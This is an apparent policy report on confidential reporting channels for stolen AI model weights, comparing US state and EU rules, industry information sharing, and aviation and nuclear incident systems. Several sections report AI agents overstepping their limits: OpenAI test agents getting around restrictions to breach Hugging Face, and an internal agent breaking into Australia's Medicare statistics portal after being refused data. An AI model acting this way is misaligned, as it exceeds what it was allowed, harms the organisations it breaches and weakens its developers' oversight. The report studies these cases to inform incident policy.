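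Lawmakers had considered broader wording. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report weight theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. An earlier version of the RAISE Act could have covered breaches by outside attackers, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The final version uses California's narrower definition.

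Only the developer has a duty to report. A company such as Fireworks AI, which hosts other companies' models, would not have to report a theft from its servers unless it had trained the frontier model itself. It could use the channel that all three laws provide for members of the public, but the states do not have to review those reports.

Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. In Illinois this duty begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These companies need not tell the state when their protections fail, but they may not lie about it, because the laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

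Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. The auditor will have to describe any material departure from the company's own security rules. That could reveal a theft, although the company may redact the version of the report it publishes.

### What the states do with a report

A report can be very short. California asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers can submit the report confidentially through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If they learn more later, they may amend the report but don't have to.

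The public cannot demand to see the reports, but other officials can receive them. California and Illinois may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office may send them to any government body, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue large developers that break the law. Illinois's attorney general receives every report directly.

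None of the laws provides for sending reports to other developers. New York requires each large developer to name three contacts, which resembles the ITDB's points of contact. But the New York contacts answer officials' questions and do not receive reports from other companies.

California will be the first state to produce totals. Its first anonymised summary is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. So few companies train models this large that readers may be able to guess which one an incident involves. A total of zero would also be weak evidence that no weights were stolen, since a developer could lose its weights without having anything to report.

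### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing internally. The case showed how hard the states' shared definition can be to apply, although weight theft was not central to it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach.

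The breach had injured nobody and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. All the conditions in that clause have to hold at once, and Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt about each:

| Condition | For a duty to report | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and public accounts did not show whether they hid their actions |
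| It did so outside a test designed to provoke this | OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company | The breach happened during a test of the models' hacking ability |
| The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents showed that they could carry out a cyberattack on their own | The actual damage was far below the law's idea of a catastrophe |

They considered the last condition the hardest to meet. They also objected that a company may need a full investigation to learn whether these conditions hold, although a report is meant to give the government that kind of information. In their view, model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they cause no harm.

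California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

The public learned of the breach because both companies disclosed it, Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI five days later. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November. The state was thus using an investigation to obtain information that its reporting law had not required.

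According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), said California still needed, among other things, to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

One argument for a narrow definition is that broad rules could produce so many minor reports that serious incidents are overlooked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives this warning and recommends voluntary information sharing for near misses. The forum is an industry body whose members include companies that would have to file the reports. Even so, the ITDB's experience with minor cases supports the warning.

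This argument is weaker for confirmed weight thefts, because they are easier to define than deception by a model and only a few companies hold frontier weights. A duty to report every attempted intrusion could produce a flood of reports, but a duty to report only confirmed copying probably would not.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect the models, and the infrastructure they run on, with adequate cybersecurity. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

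The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft of weights that has not yet led to any of these does not clearly qualify, unless the copying itself counts as serious harm to the developer's property.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more explicit. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

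| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The wording on exfiltration also covers a model that copies out its own weights. In the hypothetical theft of March 2027, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office, but would not have to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois.

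Signatories also have to provide far more detail than the American states require. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, a report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the corrective action and the root cause. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Regular updates would have suited the Fireworks case, in which the company's first account proved incomplete.

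One weakness of the Code as a reporting channel is that it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta declined to in 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but could argue that a theft that caused no further harm is not a serious incident. A signatory may also have to judge whether a breach was "serious" before it knows what the intruders took.

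Reports to the AI Office are confidential, but they might reach other governments. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which permits the Commission and member states to share such information with countries outside the EU. Of these rules, this one comes closest to the ITDB's exchange between governments, but sharing is optional and requires a confidentiality agreement with each country.

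### Federal law in the United States

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It provides for companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. The Act exempts the reports from public-records requests, and nobody can sue a company merely for filing one.

The duty depends on a final CISA regulation that defines who must report and what they must report. The agency's 2024 draft covered most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, and treated a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident. Under those terms, a large AI developer would probably have to report stolen weights even if the theft harmed nobody.

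Companies listed on a stock exchange may also have to tell investors about a theft. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a company's most valuable model could well qualify. But the disclosure is a public announcement for shareholders, and a very large company might conclude that losing one model was not material.

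The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they voluntarily share certain technical information about cyber threats in the prescribed way. That information can include a description of what attackers took, so a developer could plausibly use the law to tell other companies about a weight theft. Distillation is harder to bring under the law because it may involve only ordinary customer accounts. In April 2026 FDD urged Congress to renew the law for the long term and extend it explicitly to AI companies.

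In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which companies could exchange threat warnings with one another and with the government. In February 2026, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

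By October 2026 companies had begun to adopt a new federal safety framework. Duball describes it as self-regulatory, which suggests that it relies on companies' cooperation and creates no legal duty to report.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies already exchange some security information among themselves. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. Six took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anything they share has to belong to one of three categories:

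| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to bypass a model's safeguards, or to corrupt its training data |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act on its own |

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, such as detecting intrusions, preparing for incidents, testing models and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. A company that learned how thieves got into a competitor's network could use that information to check its own defences, but not to improve a commercial product. The ITDB similarly restricts its reports to official use.

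In May 2026 the forum said the first year had produced "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, along with practical resources against misuse. Its brief gives neither the number of exchanges nor an example of an improvement. The public therefore knows even less about this channel than about the ITDB, which publishes yearly totals. The forum also said it wanted to include more companies and explore sharing with governments.

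It is unclear whether the agreement covers a completed weight theft. The forum's web page, *FMF Information Sharing*, defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". A company that had lost its weights could share the identity of the suspected thieves and how they got in, since both are among the forum's examples. But the page does not mention completed thefts, and the forum describes no duty to disclose one. A member could warn the others about a method of attack without saying that it had already worked.

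This fits the forum's distinction between sharing information, which is continuous and runs in several directions, and reporting incidents to an authority after a defined event. Two days after the brief, the forum said in workshop slides published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, extended the cooperation on 6 April 2026. According to FDD, they planned to use the forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, and to detect and publicly report attempts to steal proprietary information. Distillation prompted the plan, but it would also seem to cover the theft of weights by a Chinese-linked group, though not by a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee with no such link.

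Companies' own policies add little to the reporting of weight theft. A Future of Life Institute review that ran to late 2025 found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level, and Google DeepMind aimed to inform authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, not on whether it has been stolen. The review also found no public evidence that xAI, which was not part of the forum's pilot, systematically shared incident information with other companies.

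The Chinese company Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with government agencies. Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful content and customer misuse to the authorities, but the institute noted that these rules are not directly tied to catastrophic risks.

### Comparison with the ITDB

A report to the ITDB reaches other governments that may be looking for the same material or facing the same smugglers. The legal channels for weight theft send a report to only one or a few authorities, which may pass it on. The Frontier Model Forum reaches other potential victims, but its pilot did not include governments. A developer that wanted to warn both its competitors and several governments about a theft would have to contact them separately.

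| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Duty | Recipients | Published totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITDB | Governments | Material out of regulatory control, with or without harm | Voluntary | Participating states; international organisations receive less detail | Yearly |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Weight theft only if it causes injury or death | Mandatory, 15 days | State emergency office, which may forward reports | Yearly from 2027 |
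| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | Same as California | Mandatory from 2027, 72 hours | Financial services department, which may forward reports | Yearly from 2028 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | Same as California | Mandatory from 2027, 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, which may forward reports | Yearly from 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Voluntary to sign, then 5 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Code provides for none |
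| US critical infrastructure act of 2022 | Companies that CISA's regulation covers | Substantial cyber incident | Mandatory under a final regulation, 72 hours | CISA, which may share with other federal agencies | Anonymised findings every quarter |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies in the pilot | Useful information about a threat; completed theft not mentioned | Voluntary | The other companies in the pilot | None |
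| April 2026 cooperation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet | Chinese-linked attempts to steal proprietary information | Voluntary | One another, with some public reporting planned | None announced |

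## Would AI companies and governments report honestly to a confidential channel?

A developer that reports a theft bears most of the burden of reporting, while much of the benefit goes to other companies, so a promise of confidentiality would probably not be enough to make developers candid. Governments have a further reason to stay silent, because some of them may be responsible for the thefts.

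### What a developer gains and risks

The clearest gain from reporting is help with the investigation. A security agency may recognise the attackers from other cases, and police can seize a server. If the developer supplies a hash or fingerprint of the stolen model, cloud companies and file-sharing sites can look for copies. Other developers may have faced the same attackers, or may use the supplier through which the attackers got in.

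However, a developer can get much of this help by calling the police. A shared channel mainly adds warnings between companies, and a company benefits from the warnings it receives, not from those it sends. Suppose one report saves each of five rivals $10 million on average and costs the company that files it $30 million in legal fees and lost business. The group is $20 million better off, but the reporting company would have done better to stay silent and read the others' reports. States in the ITDB have the same incentive to stay silent.

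The risks of reporting a theft depend on who learns of it. Customers or shareholders may sue and could use the report as evidence, particularly if it shows that the company lacked protections it had publicly described. The share price may fall if the theft becomes public. Regulators may start asking about earlier incidents. A rival that reads the report could tell customers about the company's weakness, and might learn something about an unreleased model.

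The liability protection in the US information-sharing law of 2015 lasts only until 11 December 2026, under a stopgap measure, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Industry groups want Congress to extend the protection through 2035. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the 35 groups in the coalition expect companies to share less without it. Long-term renewal is delayed because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A developer deciding today whether to join a channel cannot be sure that this protection will exist next year.

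A company has most reason to report a theft that will probably become public anyway, for example because someone has posted the weights on a website. Concealing the theft would then look worse than the theft itself. If an intelligence agency copies the files and never releases them, the company risks little by staying silent. A voluntary channel would therefore probably receive reports of leaks that outsiders can already see and miss many of the thefts that governments most need to know about.

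### Governments as victims and as thieves

Governments would also gain from such a channel. Thieves may keep their servers in another country, and a government would need that country's police to seize them. Pooled reports would also give officials a better idea of how often developers lose weights to theft, which they cannot judge from the few public cases.

A government's own intelligence agencies may have reasons not to report. An agency that has copied a foreign company's weights will not report itself. One that finds weights somebody else stole, for example on a criminal's server, might prefer to study the model quietly. Few governments want private smugglers to hold highly enriched uranium, so participants in the ITDB have a common interest in stopping them. But the most capable thieves of weights are probably states, so a channel open to many governments could include both the thief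 and the victim's government. A report to all of them would alert the thief that somebody had noticed the theft.

Even a government that took no part in a theft may want to hide how it found out. Suppose an agency has intercepted messages among three thieves. If it reports details that only those three knew, they may realise that somebody is listening and change how they communicate. The agency could send a vaguer warning, but the recipients would have less to check and might not act on it. The agency might also ask the developer to keep quiet while it watches the intruders, which would leave other companies exposed. RAND's interviews with national security experts suggest that such secrecy is common.

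### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting that April, and also told the board. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a New York Times report based on two anonymous sources (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, so nothing suggests that weights were stolen.

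OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 hack of its internal messaging system, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. Hollingworth (2024), in *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*, explains that executives saw no need to call law enforcement because the intruder had not breached the systems that host the company's AI. Fortune (2024) adds that they did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at the company, sent the board a memo warning about security.

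The executives may have judged the danger correctly, but they made the judgement alone. For about 15 months after the staff meeting, other developers had no public warning to check their own systems for the same intruder. When reporting is voluntary, the company that decides whether an incident is serious also has the most to lose from disclosing it. A channel limited to weight theft would have missed this incident even if OpenAI had reported every theft of weights.

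### The Medicare breach

In the second case, an OpenAI agent broke into a government system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

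Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
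| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs by its agents, so it may not have known about the breach for much of the delay. The four weeks it then waited before reporting it are harder to excuse. It emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff there did not notice the email for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The ITDB's network of named officials is meant to prevent this kind of delay. A named contact in Canberra might have saved about a week, but could not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

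OpenAI told the government about the flaw its agent had used, and officials closed the portal. But Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and that an inquiry would look at whether it could face criminal charges, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The inquiry would also cover why Australia's own security agencies had missed the breach. Another company in the same position might decide to report sooner, or to search its old records less carefully.

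The Australian reaction did not stop OpenAI from making further disclosures. Two days after Albanese's announcement, NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) covered another one. But by then OpenAI had publicly committed to a framework for disclosing such incidents, so staying silent would have been awkward.

Governments can also be slow to report, even when the law requires it. Services Australia took at least 50 days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of its 165 notifiable data breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The government staff in the tabled messages also worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they were ready to.

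### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing such warnings to other companies (NASA, 2026).

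The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, recognised that people would be reluctant to trust a reporting system run by the body that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA has run since 1976.

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident, and sends those cases to the authorities with the names still attached. For all other reports, an analyst can contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in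 the report that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. The FAA says nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

Apart from crimes and accidents, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. It may still learn of the same violation from another source, such as a passenger's complaint. In that case it can find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

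- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline, so pilots have a selfish reason to report quickly. The ITDB gives no one such a reason.

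NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The ITDB recorded 4,626 incidents in 33 years, and NASA receives about that many reports in two weeks, partly because the ASRS accepts minor mistakes and near misses from a very large workforce. NASA has also sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify what people report, so the volume is little evidence of accuracy.

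Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report about a confusing runway sign, but a description of a stolen frontier model would often reveal its developer. Stealing weights is also normally a crime, so under the ASRS exception for crimes, NASA would send the report to the Department of Justice with the names attached. The developer, as the victim, might welcome that, but it would lose its anonymity. Near misses, such as a developer leaving weights on an open server without anyone copying them, would fit the ASRS model better.

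The ASRS also protects individuals, whereas a developer would report as a company. Under a separate FAA policy, companies that disclose an apparent violation receive a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty, which FAA guidance describes as a way to encourage openness. Reports from individuals could still be useful for weight security. In 2023, an OpenAI employee who disagreed with the executives could have used a system like the ASRS to report the intrusion without their approval.

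### How nuclear operators share events

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) consists of the companies that run nuclear power plants. Members report unusual events to WANO, which analyses the significant ones and shares the lessons with the other members. When an event or trend is serious enough, WANO also issues recommendations that members are expected to carry out. Review teams later visit the plants to check whether the changes work. By 2013 WANO had completed 500 such reviews and was moving from reviewing each station every six years to every four.

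The reviews are confidential. In 2012 Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president, proposed publishing them, but the association's next chairman, Jacques Regaldo, declined. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he told Nuclear Engineering International. Regaldo also said that members had been reporting several hundred events a year, and that no "silent units", meaning reactors that never reported an event, remained. By contrast, most states participating in the ITDB report nothing in any given year. But WANO's leaders have an interest in describing the association as a success, and outsiders cannot read the reports to check.

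The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, another intergovernmental body, jointly run a separate system for governments to report events at nuclear plants to each other. It received 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, or 82 a year, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*. Operators seem to tell one another about more events than governments report to each other, although the figures come from different years and the two systems may have different reporting thresholds.

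WANO can also put private pressure on a careless member. After each plant review, it gives the chief executive a confidential score comparing the plant's safety with that of the worldwide industry (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). According to Physics Today, Regaldo's predecessor, Laurent Stricker, proposed releasing WANO from its duty of confidentiality when an operator failed to make progress on problems reviewers had flagged.

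Nuclear operators have an unusually strong common interest in preventing accidents, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. Many also do not compete for customers, since they sell electricity in different countries. AI developers do compete, and a theft that embarrasses one may bring business to another. They would share an interest in preventing a disaster with a stolen model, but it might not be strong enough for them to let visiting reviewers inspect how they store their weights.

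Competitors must also follow antitrust law, which forbids them to coordinate on matters such as prices. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal arrangements for information sharing to comply with these rules. A warning about an attacker's methods should raise few antitrust concerns. Developers would need more care if a report included the release date of an unfinished model, or if they all agreed to stop using a supplier after a breach.

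The aviation and nuclear systems have several features that the ITDB lacks:

| Feature | System | Possible use for weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| People or companies report directly | ASRS, WANO | An employee or a hosting company could report without waiting for a government |
| The recipient is separate from regulators and inspectors | ASRS, WANO | A developer could seek advice before facing questions from a regulator |
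| The recipient removes names | ASRS | Limited, because readers could often guess the company |
| A prompt report can avert a penalty | ASRS | A developer would gain something from its own report |
| Reviewers check whether members apply the lessons | WANO | Reviewers might find weaknesses, and perhaps thefts nobody had reported |
| The public can read individual accounts | ASRS | Smaller developers could learn from incidents without joining |

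### Should sharing have legal consequences?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that an information-sharing channel should not trigger legal duties to report. Companies will reasonably share less if taking part exposes them to such duties. The Forum also warns that short deadlines for compulsory reports may force companies to submit unreliable accounts before they have analysed what happened. The aviation system supports the first point, since the FAA gave up access to names to get more reports.

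Advocates of compulsory reporting reply that companies that report candidly are worse off under a voluntary system. Arnold and Llerena write that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and that officials will struggle to get details as long as almost all reporting is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws. OpenAI's experience fits their argument. It disclosed its agents' part in both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, and afterwards faced a lawsuit in California and possible criminal charges in Australia.

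If every developer had to report thefts, filing a report would no longer single a company out. But a mandate works only if officials can catch developers that stay silent, which is difficult because stealing weights leaves the original files in place. A dishonest developer could hide a theft whether reporting was mandatory or voluntary. A mandate would mainly change the behaviour of companies that are willing to obey the law but would not volunteer bad news.

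The two sides partly agree. The Forum accepts that authorities need formal reports of clearly defined incidents. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send a simple notice first if a full one would interfere with their response to the incident. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues likewise suggest in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies give regulators their indicators of insider threats in confidence and mostly leave them out of public summaries.

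How officials may use information that a company first shared with its peers remains in dispute. A legal duty to report usually begins when the company discovers the incident, whether or not it tells anyone else, but a message to its peers can prove when it knew. Suppose a developer warns its rivals that somebody has copied its weights, then sends a legally required report three weeks late. If the regulator could demand the warning, it could use it to prove the delay, so the company's lawyers might have advised against sending it. Under a rule like the FAA's, the regulator could not use the warning, but it could still penalise the late report if the company's security logs showed when it discovered the theft.

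## What form could a confidential channel for weight theft take?

A confidential channel for weight theft would probably need a fast alert line, for people who can block intruders or remove copies, and a slower record that developers and governments can learn from. Companies could run the channel among themselves, report to a national body, or leave governments to exchange reports as they do through the ITDB. So few companies train frontier models that none of these arrangements could reliably hide which one had lost its weights.

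### Published proposals

The Frontier Model Forum wants to build on the exchange its members already run. It names aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have faced similar problems, and recommends deciding at the outset who needs which information. It warns that if the purpose is vague, members may receive many low-value reports while an important warning is missed because nobody was assigned to receive it.

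Arnold and Llerena focus on what governments should do with reports. Most of the burden of reporting comes from producing the information, so they see little point in leaving it with a state agency that has limited authority. They want states to share it with the federal government, which leads on national security, and officials to be able to warn other companies with the same weakness. They also recommend that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents.

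Proposals for a channel between the United States and China go back at least to June 2024, when an article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, called for an AI incident hotline. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes later work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, on a "lightweight, but formalized" way for the two countries to notify each other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up such a channel.

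All of these proposals concern AI incidents in general, so how a channel would handle stolen weights has to be worked out largely by analysis, with the ITDB as a working model to adapt.

### Three possible forms

| | Company-run exchange | National body | Intergovernmental database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Member developers | Developers and hosting companies in one country | Governments, through national contacts |
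| Who reads | The other members | The body's staff, and anyone they choose to warn | Participating governments |
| Who can act | Members, on their own systems and customer accounts | That country's police and security agencies, and the companies they warn | Police and security agencies in several countries |
| How it fails | A member stays silent, or the copy is on a server that only police can seize | Officials sit on a report, or the theft happened abroad | The report arrives late, or the thief's government reads it |

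A company-run exchange sends warnings directly to the people best able to act on them. If one developer learns that intruders got in through a particular supplier's software, the others can check the same day whether they use that software. Companies can set up an exchange without a new law. But the members have no police powers and cannot make a reluctant company report. An exchange limited to developers would also leave out hosting companies such as Fireworks AI, which may be the first to notice a theft.

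A national body could compare a company's report with criminal investigations and intelligence, then warn other companies without naming the source. It would work best if separate from the regulators, as NASA's reporting system is from the aviation authority. Its usefulness would depend on what officials did with the reports. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, an institution that can receive reports may still lack the staff and procedures to act on them. The delay in reading OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach is one example.

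A national body would also have incomplete information. An American one could receive reports from all six companies in the forum's pilot, because each is American or has an American parent, but most countries have no frontier developer.

An intergovernmental database would help most when the thief or the stolen copy is in another country. However, it would be the last to receive a report, because the company would first have to tell its government and officials would have to agree on what to release. Even with many members, it would receive few reports. Almost any country can lose a radioactive source, but most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so most members would read reports but not file any.

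Such a database would also face political resistance. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US government might see even a voluntary database, which would not regulate anyone, as a first step towards such rules.

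Combining a national reporting body with direct alerts between companies looks more promising than any single form. A developer could send one report to the national body, which would remove identifying details, warn other companies and tell foreign police what they need to know. That would spare the developer from contacting everyone separately. But one slow office could then hold up every warning, so companies would still need a way to alert each other directly.

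### A two-part form for weights

The IAEA expects Part 1 of an ITDB report to give at least the date, location, incident group, type of incident, material (if known), and whether the authorities have recovered the material. Most of these also apply to stolen weights, but three need changing.

- **Location.** The country matters less when files travel over a network, and it could identify the developer. The kind of system, such as a host's server or a stolen laptop, would tell readers more.
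- **Material.** The class of model would replace the isotope and quantity. It could combine a rough level of capability with whether the developer had released the model.
- **Recovery.** Police cannot prove that they have recovered every copy. The form could instead record whether anyone has confirmed a copy, and what has happened to the copies that investigators know about.

Part 2 would describe the method, the suspects and the weaknesses that made the theft possible. Part 1 would omit the developer's name.

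A hypothetical channel has six members, Developers A to F. On 3 June 2027, Developer A discovers that somebody used a contractor's account on 20 May to open the weights of an unreleased model. It files a report the same day and updates it three weeks later.

| Part | Field | Report of 3 June | Update of 24 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date found | 3 June | 3 June |
| 1 | Date of incident | 20 May | 20 to 22 May |
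| 1 | Type | Unauthorised access | Theft |
| 1 | Group | II, intent undetermined | I, malicious |
| 1 | System | Developer's own network | Developer's own network |
| 1 | Class of model | Frontier, unreleased | Frontier, unreleased |
| 1 | Copy confirmed | No | Yes |
| 1 | Known copies | None | One, on a rented server abroad |
| 2 | Method | Contractor's password | Password stolen through a supplier's remote-maintenance tool |
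| 2 | Suspects | Unknown | A group that sells stolen data |
| 2 | Weaknesses | No alarm for large downloads | The contractor also had access that the job did not require |

On 3 June, the other five developers learn from Part 1 that somebody may have a powerful unreleased model, but not what to look for in their own systems. When A traces the password to the maintenance tool, that finding goes in Part 2. If A restricts Part 2 while the police investigate, Developer B may go on using the same tool for weeks.

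The ITDB has the same conflict between protecting an investigation and warning others. This conflict could matter more for weights, because developers may share suppliers and the same intruders can attack several companies in a day. One remedy would be to separate the technical signs of the attack from the account of what went wrong at A. The other developers could receive the name of the tool and the address of the intruders' server at once, while the contractor's name, the suspects and A's missing alarm could stay in Part 2.

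What could be done about the server would depend on the form of the channel. In a company-run exchange, A could ask the firm renting out the server to disconnect it, but could not compel the firm to do so or to preserve the evidence. A national body could ask its own police to contact their counterparts abroad. Through an intergovernmental database, the foreign government would receive the information, but perhaps only after the thieves had moved the files. Even seizing the server would not resolve the case, because the thieves had the weights for more than a month and could have copied them again.

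### Why six companies can't stay anonymous

Leaving A's name off the form would not hide A's identity for long, because each of the other five developers could rule itself out and would have only five candidates left. If the ITDB removed country names from its reports, an unaffected state would still have 144 candidates.

More generally, if k members fit the description in Part 1, and all are equally likely to have reported, an unaffected member among them can guess the right one with a probability of

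1 / (k − 1)

| Members that fit the description | Candidates left | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 144 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 39 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |

A's anonymity therefore depends on how many members fit the description, which may be far fewer than the total membership. If only three of the six developers have an unreleased frontier model, and B is one of them, B has two candidates left. Recruiting 34 smaller companies would not help A, because B would know they had no such model to lose.

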